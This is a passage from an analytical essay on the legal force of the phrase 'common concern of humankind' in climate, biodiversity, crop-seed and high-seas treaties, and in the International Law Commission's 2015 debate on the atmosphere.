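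*A tick the box exercise?* (2026), a critique by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, points out that reviewers are not allowed to judge whether human rights safeguards are adequate or whether the reported information is credible. They also cannot impose penalties. Any extra material a state supplies during a review stays confidential unless the state later publishes it, so outsiders cannot check it either.

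A second-round review of Tunisia's reporting on a scheme with Japan suggests that the item ranks low. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review under Article 6, paragraph 2* (2026) records an inconsistency on the recital but does not class it as significant. The reviewers did call five inconsistencies significant, on matters such as the authorisation and tracking of credits, and linked their significance to an effect on the emissions accounts. By that test, a poor answer on human rights is unlikely ever to be significant, because it doesn't change the number of tonnes.

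The rules could become stricter. The parties are due to begin reviewing them in 2028 and to consider whether they need more safeguards. However, Carbon Market Watch reports that at the Belém conference in November 2025, some countries proposed a programme of work on improving the reviews, but others strongly opposed it and the proposal dropped out of the final text.

### Does the preamble have any effect?

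A preamble has some legal effect. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context, which includes the preamble, and in the light of the treaty's purpose. A preamble can therefore help a court choose between two plausible readings of an article, but it cannot supply an article that the parties left out. In its 1966 *South West Africa* judgment, the International Court of Justice described the preamble of the UN Charter as the moral and political basis for the Charter's specific provisions, and held that such considerations are not in themselves rules of law.

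Ahmad and Bogdanova argue that once states recognise climate change as a common concern, the obstacles to climate action are common concerns too, including the slow spread of clean technology to developing countries. Article 4 already obliges the richer parties to take "all practicable steps" to promote and finance technology transfer, "as appropriate". A developing country could argue that, in view of the first recital, a rich state may not judge what is practicable solely by its own commercial interests. This argument is credible because it relies on the wording of article 4, without which the recital would give the developing country nothing to enforce.

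The climate convention's preamble also contains recitals on sovereignty, which a government that wanted to resist outside scrutiny would cite. An interpreter has to read all 23 recitals together as context, which probably weakens the first one, on common concern, considerably.

Parties to the climate regime have used the phrase "common concern of humankind" mostly to introduce other points. The Glasgow decision on carbon trading recalls the Paris recital in its preamble, as does a decision from the same year on non-market cooperation, quoted in Gender Climate Tracker's *Work programme under the framework for non-market approaches* (2021). The reporting duty is the phrase's most concrete use up to 2026. The phrase has not set any state's emissions target or given the conference of the parties power over a state that misses one. Courts outside the regime have also drawn on the recitals, most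 prominently the International Court of Justice in 2025.

The climate regime's own documents differ on how the Paris recital connects common concern to human rights. In the secretariat's 2025 report, parties should respect human rights "since" climate change is a common concern, which makes common concern the reason to respect them. The 2026 review of Tunisia joins the two ideas with "and", without making one the reason for the other. The recital's wording allows both readings, and neither paraphrase is binding.

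## The biodiversity convention and the treaty on crop plants

Most plants and animals live inside national borders, and people can sell and patent products made from them. States therefore have more to lose by sharing living resources than by sharing concern for the climate. They first tried a version of common heritage, in 1983, but largely abandoned it within a decade.

### The 1983 undertaking

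In November 1983 the member states of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources. These are seeds, cuttings and other material from which people can grow or breed plants. Breeders need a wide range of them, because resistance to a new disease may exist only in an old farm variety or a wild relative of the crop. Under Article 1, the Undertaking was based on the "universally accepted principle that plant genetic resources are ..." and should therefore be available without restriction.

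In practice, "heritage" meant open access. Governments that joined would let others collect and export samples for research, breeding or conservation, free of charge, in exchange for other samples, or on agreed terms. The undertaking planned an international network of gene banks, but it had no equivalent of the seabed authority's power to license use and share the proceeds. The undertaking was not binding, and when joining, each government stated how far it could apply the principles.

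Even then, not everyone accepted the principle. According to the Farmers' Rights Project's *Twenty-second Session of the FAO Conference, Rome, 1983*, disputes over intellectual property had arisen during the negotiations.

Countries with large seed industries objected to how much the heritage included. Article 2 of the undertaking covered wild plants and old farm varieties, but also newly developed varieties and "elite and current breeders' lines", the unfinished material that a company may have spent years developing. Many of these countries granted plant breeders' rights, which resemble patents and let a breeder control sales of a new variety. UPOV, the international body for such rights, was later asked to help draft an agreed interpretation of the undertaking. It listed the articles on heritage, breeders' lines and free access as the main points of controversy.

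Developing countries had the opposite complaint. FAO's resolution recognised that most wild plants and old varieties were in developing countries, many of which lacked the facilities to breed from them. Open access was most useful to countries with laboratories and seed companies. If those countries then exempted their companies' varieties from open access, developing countries would have to pay for varieties bred from seed they had supplied for free.

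The member states dealt with these complaints in three resolutions annexed to FAO's *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources*. In 1989 they agreed that breeders' rights were compatible with the undertaking and recognised "Farmers' Rights", based on the work of generations of farmers in developing and conserving crops. In 1991 they made the heritage principle subject to states' sovereignty over their plant genetic resources. Little then remained of the original idea that states held these plants for mankind, because a state could refuse access to them.

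### What the biodiversity convention settled

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity separates conservation from control over the resources being conserved. In the preamble, reproduced in the CBD Secretariat's *Convention on Biological Diversity* (2011), the parties affirm "that the conservation of biological diversity is a common concern of humankind". In the next recital they reaffirm "that States have sovereign rights over their own biological resources". The recital after that makes states responsible for conserving their biological diversity and using their resources sustainably.

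The parties "reaffirmed" sovereignty but only "affirmed" common concern, which suggests that they regarded sovereignty as existing law and common concern as something newer. Only sovereignty reappears in the articles. Article 3 sets out the rights and responsibilities over natural resources that the climate convention mentions only in its preamble. Under article 15, "the authority to determine access to genetic resources rests with the national governments".

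Article 15 contains the main bargain. A foreign user needs the "prior informed consent" of the state providing the resource, unless that state decides otherwise, and access must be on "mutually agreed terms". Providing states must try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. All parties must take measures aimed at sharing research results and commercial benefits fairly with the providing state. Developing countries gained control and a claim to payment, while industrialised countries kept the possibility of access. Article 16 also requires transfers of patented technology to respect "adequate and effective protection" of intellectual property.

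The convention also divides the cost of conservation. Parties must adopt national strategies and, "as far as possible and as appropriate", create protected areas and restore damaged ecosystems. As under the climate convention, developed countries must help pay developing countries' extra costs. This is the part of the treaty that common concern explains best, because if the whole world benefits from a forest's survival, it is unfair to make the country that has the forest pay the entire cost of conserving it.

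### A company looks for a wild plant

Suppose a drug company wants to test a shrub that grows wild in a tropical country, and both that country and the company's home state have joined the convention. The company applies to the authority named in the tropical country's law and explains what it wants to collect and why. The government should not impose restrictions that run counter to the convention's objectives, but it may refuse any particular request.

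If the government agrees, the two sides negotiate a contract. In this invented case, the company pays $50,000 for the samples, trains two local chemists and promises 1% of sales from any resulting drug. The convention sets none of these terms. If local healers already use the shrub, the convention encourages sharing the benefits fairly with their community, subject to national law.

Ten years later the company patents a compound from the shrub and sells $200 million of the drug a year, so it owes $2 million a year. The money goes to the providing country, or to whomever the contract names, and the convention does not require anyone to spend it on conservation. A neighbouring country where the same shrub grows receives nothing. If the company stops paying, the main remedy is a claim under the contract. The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty of 2010, helps by requiring its parties to check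 that users in their territory obtained the necessary consent. The CBD Secretariat's *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* reaffirms sovereign rights in its preamble.

Common concern plays no part in this transaction. The providing country's right to refuse or charge comes from sovereignty, and the duty to pay comes from a contract.

The company might also avoid the contract. It could ask the neighbouring country for a lower price, or use a specimen that a botanical garden acquired before the convention existed, which article 15 generally does not cover. If a public database already contains the genetic sequence, the company might not need the plant at all. The convention's parties created a shared fund to address this last problem. The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) describes it as part of a multilateral system for sharing benefits from sequence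 data. Researchers may compare thousands of sequences from many countries, so negotiating a separate contract for each would be impractical.

The bilateral contracts have brought in little money. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), writing for the law firm Covington, found only 22 countries that reported any monetary benefits. Those countries reported a total of about $50 million over an average of 8.5 years, or roughly $270,000 per country per year, plus about $4 million for traditional knowledge connected with the resources. Other countries reported zero or left the section on monetary benefits blank, so the true total may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to pay for much conservation.

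### The shared pool of crops

A modern wheat variety can have ancestors from dozens of countries, so separate contracts would be especially awkward for crops. In 2001 FAO's members adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which replaced case-by-case bargaining with common terms for certain crops.

Its preamble calls these resources "a common concern of all countries", because all countries depend heavily on crops that originated elsewhere. This justification is narrower than the biodiversity convention's because it rests only on the mutual dependence of states. The treaty also recognises states' sovereign rights over the resources. Kayhan (2018), in *Uluslararası Hukukta İnsanlığın Ortak Kaygısı Kavramı*, notes that the official Turkish translation renders "concern" with a word meaning "interest", which he considers too weak to convey the seriousness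 of a threat. The milder word arguably fits this treaty, since the preamble describes something all countries need.

The pool covers 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage species. It contains about 2.6 million samples, held in national and international gene banks, according to *Last minute attempt to hijack the ITPGRFA ends up in spectacular flop*, an account of recent talks from a campaign group, the International Planning Committee for Food Sovereignty. A breeder who wants a sample signs a standard contract instead of negotiating with the crop's country of origin. The contract allows use for research, breeding and training in food and agriculture, so a drug company could not use a sample to develop a medicine.

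The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025), by a service that reports on UN environmental talks, describes two ways of paying:

- The breeder pays 0.77% of gross sales of a new product containing material from the pool, but only if other people cannot freely use the product for research and breeding.
- The breeder pays 0.5% of gross sales of all its products from the same crop, whether or not they contain material from the pool or are freely available.

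Suppose a company uses a sample from the pool to breed a new wheat and sells $10 million of the seed a year. Under the first option, it owes $77,000 a year if a patent prevents other breeders from using the variety, and nothing if they may use it. Under the second option, a company with total wheat seed sales of $30 million owes $150,000 a year whether or not other breeders may use the variety.

The exemption in the first option is large. Plant breeders' rights normally stop competitors from selling a protected variety but allow them to breed from it. A company can therefore have an exclusive right to sell its seed and still avoid the compulsory payment.

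Payments go into a Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports crop conservation and farming projects, mainly in developing countries. The fund's fifth round approved 28 projects worth $11 million. Most of the fund's money does not come from seed companies. Spain, speaking for the European group in November 2025, said compulsory payments by users made up only 2% of contributions. The fund received no voluntary private-sector contributions in 2024–2025. Delegates deleted a paragraph recording this, at the request of the United States.

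### Is the pool common heritage under another name?

The crop treaty is much closer to common heritage than its label suggests, because it has a system of payment. The 1983 undertaking had no such system, although it used the word "heritage", which the treaty avoids.

| | 1983 undertaking | 1992 biodiversity convention | 2001 crop treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "a heritage of mankind" | Conservation is "a common concern of humankind" | Crop resources are "a common concern of all countries" |
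| Control of the resource | Open access in principle | The state where it is found | States, which have agreed to pool listed crops |
| Permission | Holders should allow access | Consent for each case | One standard contract |
| Who receives payment | No general payment | The providing state, under a contract | A shared fund |

Three features of the pool resemble the seabed regime. First, a recipient may not claim intellectual property rights that restrict access to a sample in the form received from the pool. This rule against appropriation is limited, since it leaves room for rights over what the breeder makes from the sample. Second, the money goes to a shared fund wherever the sample came from. Third, FAO can enforce the standard contract on behalf of the whole system, much as a trustee would, even though it neither supplied nor received the seed.

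But this common heritage depends on states' consent. States created the pool by exercising their sovereign rights, and mankind has no prior claim to the seeds. Governments decide together which crops to list, and the compulsory rules apply only to samples of those crops that are in the public domain and under governments' control. A state can also leave the treaty, whereas no state can withdraw part of the deep seabed from the common heritage. The pool is best understood as ordinary state property in law that is managed day to day as common heritage, which also explains why it has been so difficult to enlarge.

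### The failed attempt to enlarge the pool

The treaty's members began negotiating a reform in 2013, mainly to increase payments from users. Switzerland later proposed extending the pool from the listed crops to all plant genetic resources for food and agriculture. Developed countries argued that a larger pool would attract more users and therefore more money. Developing countries wanted the money before the pool was extended. The talks collapsed in 2019 and resumed in 2022.

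The members tried to finish negotiations in Lima in November 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they disagreed on three main points. Most developing countries were uncomfortable with including all crops, citing national sovereignty. They also wanted payments for the use of genetic sequence data to be compulsory, while some developed countries wanted them to be voluntary. Finally, developing countries preferred subscriptions as the only payment option because they would bring in predictable income, but many developed countries wanted to keep the option of paying for single samples.

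On the last evening the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, proposed adopting a revised contract at once and settling the payment rates and the list of crops at the next session. Many developed countries supported this. Developing countries objected that they were seeing a complex legal text late in the evening, in English only, after days of closed meetings. In *Seed Treaty*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) say the compromise clearly favoured developed countries. It would have secured the new contract while postponing much of what developing countries wanted.

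The members reached no agreement and only noted the proposal in the meeting's report, so the old list and payment rates remain in force. *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, called this a reprieve for countries rich in biodiversity. The outcome was also a setback for their farmers, who would benefit from a working fund. The developing countries' caution was still reasonable, because two decades of access had produced very few compulsory payments.

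Delegates in Lima also weakened the language of common responsibility. In a separate resolution, after consultations between the United States and Paraguay, they changed the "shared responsibility" of conserving crop resources to a "shared interest". A state can have an interest in conservation without having any obligation to others. The edit left the treaty's preamble unchanged, but it suggests that some governments still see a legal or political risk in words that imply a burden.

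### The phrase in the 2022 framework

The parties to the biodiversity convention used "common concern" again in December 2022, in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. The framework recognises that reversing the loss of biological diversity, for the benefit of all living beings, is a common concern of humankind. This goes further than the 1992 recital because the task is now to reverse the loss rather than to conserve what existed, and because the intended beneficiaries include other species.

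The parties adopted the framework as a decision, not a treaty. It has 23 targets for 2030, including the conservation of 30% of land and sea, but each state sets its own national targets. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Report Finds Growing Global Commitment to Biodiversity Goals* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the convention's 196 parties have set such targets, and that fewer than half of the national targets the parties assessed are on track. Current pledges also fall well short of the 30% goal. States have readily accepted the shared goals but kept control over how much they contribute. Critics can cite the phrase "common concern" when they object to a weak national target, but they cannot use the framework to make a government raise it.

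### Could common concern limit seed patents?

The international lawyer Aline Jaeckel argues in *Intellectual Property Rights and the Conservation of Plant Biodiversity* (2013) that the obligation to conserve plant diversity should itself count as a common concern of humankind, which would give the phrase more force. A state would then conserve its plants on humankind's behalf, instead of merely managing its own resources, as it does now. This duty would justify, and even require, limits on private intellectual property over plants and related processes.

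Jaeckel argues that TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, leaves states too little freedom to balance private rights against public interests. Jaeckel would let states keep their sovereignty but wants them to use it to serve common concerns rather than invoke it to avoid them. The proposal resembles Ahmad and Bogdanova's argument about obstacles to climate action.

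The biodiversity convention gives this argument some support. Article 16 requires parties to cooperate so that intellectual property rights "are supportive of and do not run counter to its objectives". Article 22 leaves existing treaty rights intact except where using them "would cause a serious damage or threat to biological diversity". If patents encouraged farmers to replace many local varieties with a few commercial ones, a government that restricted those patents could cite both articles.

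This argument faces several strong objections. Article 22 refers to existing agreements, and TRIPS came two years later, so it is doubtful that the exception applies. The provisions of Article 16 that promote technology transfer also protect intellectual property. And a recital about common concern cannot easily override a detailed trade agreement. TRIPS already lets states refuse patents on plants if they protect new plant varieties in some other effective way. A government worried about seed patents may therefore have a simpler solution than a new principle of international law.

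The factual link between patents and lost diversity is also uncertain. FAO's 1983 undertaking already warned that farmers were abandoning old varieties for new ones and people were clearing forests to expand farmland. Both can happen without patents. For example, farmers often choose new seed because it has higher yields. Jaeckel's proposal would need evidence that intellectual property itself worsens the loss, and by how much. Limiting patents could also reduce income for the crop treaty's fund, because the 0.77% payment is due only when a company restricts other breeders' use of its product.

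## Other treaties, and the high seas agreement that left the formula out

States have written "common concern" into very few treaties. Lothian counted four in 2021: the climate convention, the biodiversity convention, the treaty on crop plants and a 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage. The Paris Agreement makes five. Like the crop treaty, the cultural heritage convention omits "of humankind", and it does not specify whose concern it is.

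### Similar words in other texts

Several other treaties contain wording that is easy to confuse with the phrase. All the wording in the table comes from preambles.

| Treaty | Wording | What it describes | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention, 1946 | "in the common interest" | Rapid recovery of whale stocks | Near miss: an interest in a resource that the parties wanted to keep hunting |
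| Tropical tuna convention, 1949 | "of common concern" | Tuna and other fish in the eastern Pacific | Near miss: the right words, but for two governments and one fishery |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | "in the interest of all mankind" | Peaceful use of Antarctica | Near miss: all of mankind, but no shared problem |
| Desertification convention, 1994 | "the urgent concern of the international community" | Harm from desertification and drought | Near miss: a worry that states and organisations share |
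| Cultural heritage convention, 2003 | "the common concern to safeguard" | Traditions such as songs, rituals and crafts | A loose variant |
| Mercury convention, 2013 | "a chemical of global concern" | Mercury | Near miss: a description of how far a pollutant travels |

The desertification convention is the most surprising of these. Governments called for it at the 1992 Rio summit, where they also opened the climate and biodiversity conventions for signature, so its negotiators must have known the phrase "common concern of humankind". They chose "international community" instead, and specified that this includes states and international organisations. Humankind is a larger group, since it also includes people not yet born.

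Another recital calls desertification and drought problems of global dimension because they affect all regions of the world. This is a weaker claim than the one about climate change, because Niger and Spain can both lose farmland to drought without either causing the other's loss. The convention's title even refers to the affected countries, "particularly in Africa".

Leaving out the phrase made little difference to the duties. Countries with degraded land must prepare action programmes, and developed countries must provide "substantial financial resources". The climate convention shares burdens in a similar way, which suggests that this sharing never depended much on the words "common concern".

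The 2003 convention uses "common concern" and "heritage of humanity" in the same recital, but neither has its usual legal meaning. "Concern" means something like a shared wish, and nobody manages the heritage on humanity's behalf. In Article 19, the parties recognise that safeguarding this heritage is "of general interest to humanity", and "to that end undertake to cooperate". The binding part of the treaty thus derives a duty to cooperate from a near synonym of common concern. No treaty has formally done this with the phrase itself. States may have found the duty easy to accept because protecting songs and crafts places little burden on them.

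### Water, sea level, money, inequality and plastic

Scholars want to apply the phrase much more widely than states do. Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, argued in 2012 that the availability and use of fresh water should count as a common concern. Water meets some of Soltau's criteria better than others. The harm can be grave and practically irreversible, because some aquifers take thousands of years to refill. But most shortages are local or regional, and the countries along a river can probably solve their problem better without involving the rest of the world. The label would add most where the water lies entirely inside one state, since the law on shared rivers does not apply there, but governments would also resist it most in those cases.

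Aylin Yildiz, a researcher at the World Trade Institute in Switzerland, proposed treating sea-level rise as a common concern of humankind at a webinar in March 2021. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law summarised her talk in *Rising Sea Levels*. She urged the International Law Commission, which had a study group on sea-level rise, to work out what follows from common concern. One of her worries was that a state might protect itself in ways that leave its neighbours worse off. She thought common concern would require states to share responsibility equitably.

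However, sea-level rise is an adverse effect of climate change, so the climate convention has covered it since 1992. The convention lacks rules on who must take in the people of an island being submerged and who must pay, and a second declaration of common concern would not add them. The study group was also hard to persuade, because it had excluded responsibility and liability from its work, as well as questions of peace and security, which were Yildiz's main test for a common concern.

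Three doctoral theses from Cottier's research project, which ran from 2015 to 2021, applied the phrase to subjects further from its origins. Judith Schäli applied it to marine plastic, Lucía Satragno to monetary stability and Alexander Beyleveld to economic inequality.

Plastic pollution is the easiest to justify as a common concern, because currents carry one country's rubbish to another's beaches and no state can clean up the ocean alone. Monetary crises also spread across borders, but the International Monetary Fund already exists to deal with them, and its members have undertaken to collaborate on exchange rates. Inequality is the hardest to justify, because much of the gap between rich and poor inside a country depends on its own taxes, schools and wages, although low-tax countries limit what other governments can collect.

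### Does wide use weaken the label?

If "common concern" covers the climate, currencies and income gaps, it may come to mean only that a problem is serious. Yildiz replied that a problem must have cross-border effects and also threaten international peace and security, "and perhaps also international welfare". Accepting every cross-border problem, Yildiz argued, would "water down the principle". Ahmad and Bogdanova defend Cottier's threshold for the same reason.

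This is a reasonable answer in principle, but the threshold has rarely excluded anything. Ahmad and Bogdanova report that the doctrine proved useful in every area the project studied. The researchers presumably chose promising areas, so this result does not discredit the threshold, but a threshold that every area meets does little to limit the category. Ahmad and Bogdanova also consider obstacles to climate action to be common concerns, which would widen the category further.

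Nobody is responsible for applying the threshold. Yildiz described recognition as a diplomatic process in which states and others make claims, hear experts and eventually reach a consensus. Governments have been far stricter than scholars about using the label. Diluting it would matter more if it brought definite duties, but governments would then have an even stronger reason to use it sparingly.

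### The dispute over deep-sea genes

States had an obvious opportunity to use the phrase again when they negotiated a treaty on the high seas. In 2004 the General Assembly set up a working group on marine life beyond national jurisdiction, and in 2023 states adopted an agreement on the subject under the Law of the Sea Convention. People usually call it the High Seas Treaty or the BBNJ Agreement, after "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction". It covers the high seas, meaning the water beyond the zones of coastal states, and the Area beneath, which together make up about 64% of the ocean's surface.

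Under the Law of the Sea Convention, every state is free to sail, fish and do research on the high seas, within limits. The minerals of the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, are common heritage. Neither set of rules mentions marine genetic resources, which are material from marine organisms whose genes may be useful. For example, a microbe from a hot vent on the seabed might produce an enzyme that works at high temperatures. A company could take one sample and manufacture the enzyme on land.

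The United States, Japan and Russia argued that freedom of the seas applied, so anyone could collect such a microbe without owing anything. As Lothian explains, supporters of this view relied on article 133 of the convention, which defines the Area's "resources" as minerals. The G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, relied on article 136, which makes both the Area and its resources common heritage. They argued that the rules for a resource depend on the zone where someone finds it, not on whether it is alive.

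The definition in article 133 favours the first side, but the convention's drafters had not considered genetic resources, so its wording could hardly settle the matter. The sums at stake may also have been small. Lothian found very little evidence that anyone was developing these resources on a commercial scale. She cites David Leary and Kim Juniper, who described a "gold fever" and compared it to earlier hopes for manganese nodules, the mineral lumps whose expected value had shaped the seabed rules.

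### How common concern dropped out

During preparatory talks in 2016, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, proposed common concern as a governing principle. It wanted benefit sharing to focus on science. Researchers would put samples and raw data into open collections that laboratories in poorer countries could use.

The phrase still appeared in a few background papers, the last from December 2018, but not in the revised draft of November 2019. Lothian thinks four main topics displaced it: genetic resources, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and help with skills and technology. She does not name any government that fought to keep it.

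In her article, she tried to bring it back before the next round of talks. She argued that common concern would give the international community a right, in the form of a legitimate interest in marine life and its genetic resources, and a duty to help protect them. States that favoured freedom could accept this because nobody would own the resources or license their use. Developing countries would get a legal basis for sharing benefits, and several had already signalled that they might give up common heritage in return for tangible gains.

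Lothian also suggested a way to reassure companies, which treat samples and data as trade secrets. Collectors could keep them private for a reasonable period, long enough to publish or apply for a patent, but would then have to share them. She wanted the phrase "common concern of humankind" in both the preamble and the operative parts.

Her proposal was a sensible basis for sharing data but a weak one for sharing money. A "legitimate interest" in a microbe does not establish that a company owes anyone a percentage of its sales, and much of the disagreement between the two sides was about such payments. Developing countries would have given up a claim to shared property in exchange for a phrase that had produced very few enforceable duties in thirty years.

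### What the negotiators did instead

Negotiators finished the text in March 2023 without choosing between common heritage and the freedom of the high seas. Article 7 lists common heritage among the principles that guide the parties, alongside the freedom of marine scientific research "together with other freedoms of the high seas". Carbon Brief's *What does the ‘High Seas Treaty’ mean for climate change and biodiversity?* reports that some observers disliked the treaty's nickname because it emphasised freedom of the seas.

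The reference to common heritage is limited to the principle "which is set out in the Convention", and the convention sets it out for the Area. A government that never accepted common heritage for genes can therefore agree to article 7 and keep its old position.

The detailed rules still resemble those of common heritage in several ways. No state may claim sovereignty over genetic resources beyond national jurisdiction, and states may use them only for peaceful purposes. But a collector, unlike a seabed mining company, needs no permission and only has to notify the other parties through a shared information system. By late 2026 the United Nations had posted two such notices on its website.

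The payments are further from common heritage than the label suggests. Until the parties agree on a permanent system, each developed party must pay a special fund half as much as it contributes to the agreement's budget. A country that contributes $400,000 to the budget owes the fund $200,000, even if none of its companies has collected any microbes. The payment depends on wealth rather than use of the resource, which is closer to the burden sharing that scholars associate with common concern. The crop treaty, by contrast, uses the language of common concern but charges some users of the resource.

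### Did the omission matter?

Li and Xing (2024), in *A critical appraisal of the BBNJ agreement*, criticise the negotiators for not recognising the decline of the high seas as a common concern of humankind. They point to warming, loss of oxygen, acidification, plastic and overuse, all of which cross borders. In their view, the phrase would highlight shared obligations and help states cooperate, although they acknowledge it still has no generally accepted legal definition.

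Li and Xing's choice of what to call a common concern is better than Lothian's in one respect. Lothian wanted to declare the "conservation and sustainable use" of marine life a common concern, which mostly directs attention to what people do at sea. But much of the damage Li and Xing list begins on land, in power stations and badly run rubbish dumps, which common heritage could not easily cover.

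Omitting "common concern" from the 2023 high seas agreement probably made little practical difference, though the phrase might have helped a court interpret a vague article. The Law of the Sea Convention already obliges states to act against marine pollution from land, and the climate convention covers the effects of warming. The 2023 agreement requires its parties to cooperate, and in the preamble they express a desire to act as "stewards of the ocean" for present and future generations. They adopted most of what common concern usually implies without using the phrase.

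### When states want the stronger label

The outcome looks odd given the history of the biodiversity convention. According to Lothian, when experts began discussing that treaty in 1988, delegates strongly resisted calling biological diversity a common resource of mankind. Some feared they would have to share benefits, and others feared losing sovereignty. By July 1990 most of them preferred "common interest or concern".

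The main difference is where the resource lies. Developing countries have their own forests and crop varieties, so they insisted on sovereignty over them. They have no territory in the deep sea, and few of them have the ships and laboratories to exploit it. They would give up nothing by accepting common heritage there, and it might bring them money. Many industrialised countries have also been consistent, wanting easy access to both kinds of resource.

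States therefore seem to prefer the stronger label, common heritage, when it gives them a claim to something outside their borders that others would otherwise take. Common concern mainly gives them a share of the work, so fewer states argue for it in a dispute about benefits. One agreement is limited evidence for this, and common heritage had the advantage of already being in the parent convention. Opponents of common heritage also accepted it only in a restricted form.

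### The agreement in 2026

States adopted the agreement by consensus on 19 June 2023, although Russia distanced itself from the decision. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023) notes that several delegations welcomed the reference to common heritage. The agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties and 145 signatories, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. Six more states, including Germany, Canada and Australia, joined during the General Assembly's September meetings, bringing the number of parties to 100, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

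The parties will hold their first conference in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. Only states that have ratified the agreement can vote. South Africa signed in June 2025 but will probably miss its chance to vote, according to *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* (Walters, 2026). The conference has to set up a secretariat and subsidiary bodies. *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) explains that it must also decide how to activate the agreement's funds. Developing countries' financial gains will depend largely on those funds.

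## The International Law Commission's guidelines on the atmosphere

The negotiators of the high seas agreement left out "common concern" without saying why. The International Law Commission removed the phrase from its text on the atmosphere in 2015, gave its reasons, and put the phrase back in 2021. Its debates show what effects international lawyers feared the phrase might have.

The General Assembly elects the Commission's 34 members as individuals, although many have worked for foreign ministries. One member serves as special rapporteur for each topic, writing reports and proposing a text. After a general debate, a Drafting Committee works out the wording. The Commission adopts the text on "first reading", invites governments to comment, and adopts a final version on "second reading". Governments also discuss the Commission's work every autumn in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's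 legal committee.

### The conditions of 2013

Shinya Murase proposed the topic in 2011. Sand and Wiener explain in *Towards a New International Law of the Atmosphere?* (2016) that he wanted to give the atmosphere a comprehensive regime similar to the one for the oceans. The existing rules were scattered among treaties and agencies dealing with aircraft, ships, radiation, ozone and much else.

The Commission took up the topic in August 2013 and appointed Murase special rapporteur, but only on conditions that members called the "understanding". The International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) reproduces them. The work could not interfere with political negotiations, including those on climate change, ozone depletion and long-range air pollution. It would also not deal with:

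- states' liability for damage
- the polluter-pays principle, under which those who pollute should bear the cost
- the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm
- differentiated responsibilities
- transfers of money and technology to developing countries
- particular substances under negotiation, such as black carbon, a component of soot
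- outer space

Murase had to produce guidelines, which could not fill gaps in existing treaties or impose rules or principles that those treaties did not already contain.

Outside lawyers were dismayed. The SHARES Project (2013), a research group at the University of Amsterdam, called this an "extremely limited mandate" in a commentary. Sand and Wiener blamed the major powers, especially the five permanent members of the Security Council, which did not want the Commission to interfere with their negotiations. They found the exclusion of soot particularly hard to defend, because fine particles in outdoor air caused about 3.2 million early deaths in 2010. Enrique Candioti, the Commission's Argentine member, called the understanding "a disgrace".

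Sand and Wiener also doubted that a drafting exercise could disrupt diplomacy, and pointed out that no talks on amending the ozone treaties were pending. They were too confident about ozone, since Michael Wood, the British member, warned in May 2015 that parties to the Montreal Protocol, the main ozone treaty, were discussing hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. The parties adopted an amendment on them in October 2016. Still, a non-binding text on general principles would probably not have prevented the amendment.

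The understanding did not mention common concern. Georg Nolte, the German member, thought it left the Commission free to consider the phrase, but opponents could now argue that Murase was exceeding his mandate as well as getting the law wrong.

### Murase's draft guideline 3

In his first report, in 2014, Murase included common concern in a guideline on the atmosphere's legal status. In his second, he made it the title of draft guideline 3, which declared that "the degradation of atmospheric conditions is a common concern of humankind". According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3244th meeting* (2015), he explained when introducing the second report on 4 May 2015 that he had followed the climate convention in applying the phrase to a harmful change rather than to a task such as conservation, because he expected states to accept this more readily.

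Some members had told him the year before that common concern was too weak and that he should use common heritage instead. He replied that common heritage had failed almost everywhere except the seabed. He even thought the 1972 convention on world heritage sites, which refers to the "world heritage of mankind as a whole", was closer to common concern in its tone and consequences.

Draft guideline 4 declared a general obligation to protect the atmosphere, and draft guideline 5 an obligation to cooperate in doing so. Murase called these two and draft guideline 3, on common concern, a "trinity". He said common concern did not create substantive obligations for states, but "supplemented" the creation of the two general ones. He also denied in the report that it gave every state standing to sue over damage to the atmosphere. He described the obligation to protect as one owed to all states, but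 thought that even this would not let any state bring a case.

The meaning of "supplemented" depended on whether the two obligations already existed. If they did, common concern added little to them, and if they did not, Murase seemed to be using the phrase to create them, which he said it could not do. Huang Huikang, the Chinese member, asked how a concept could create two general obligations and no specific ones. Sean Murphy, the American member, suggested that if the phrase was only a supplement, the Commission could drop guideline 3 and focus on the other two.

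Murase had also changed his position between his first and second reports. Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, from Thailand, quoted the first, in which Murase had written that the concept would "certainly lead to the creation of substantive legal obligations" enforceable on behalf of all. The second report was much more modest, but members who remembered the first had some reason to worry about what the phrase might lead to.

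### What the members objected to

Twenty-two members spoke in the debate. The Commission's records paraphrase the speakers, so the quotations from the debate may not be their exact words.

According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3246th meeting* (2015), Murphy argued that states had deliberately avoided the phrase "common concern of humankind". He said that no treaty called atmospheric degradation a common concern. The climate convention came closest, but its phrase did not appear in the Kyoto Protocol, the ozone treaties, the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution and its eight protocols, or the conventions on desertification and mercury. Of the ten states that commented on the phrase in the autumn of 2014, eight expressed serious concerns, mostly because nobody had defined it. Murphy thought states had abandoned it because academics had given it meanings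 that the negotiators of 1992 never intended.

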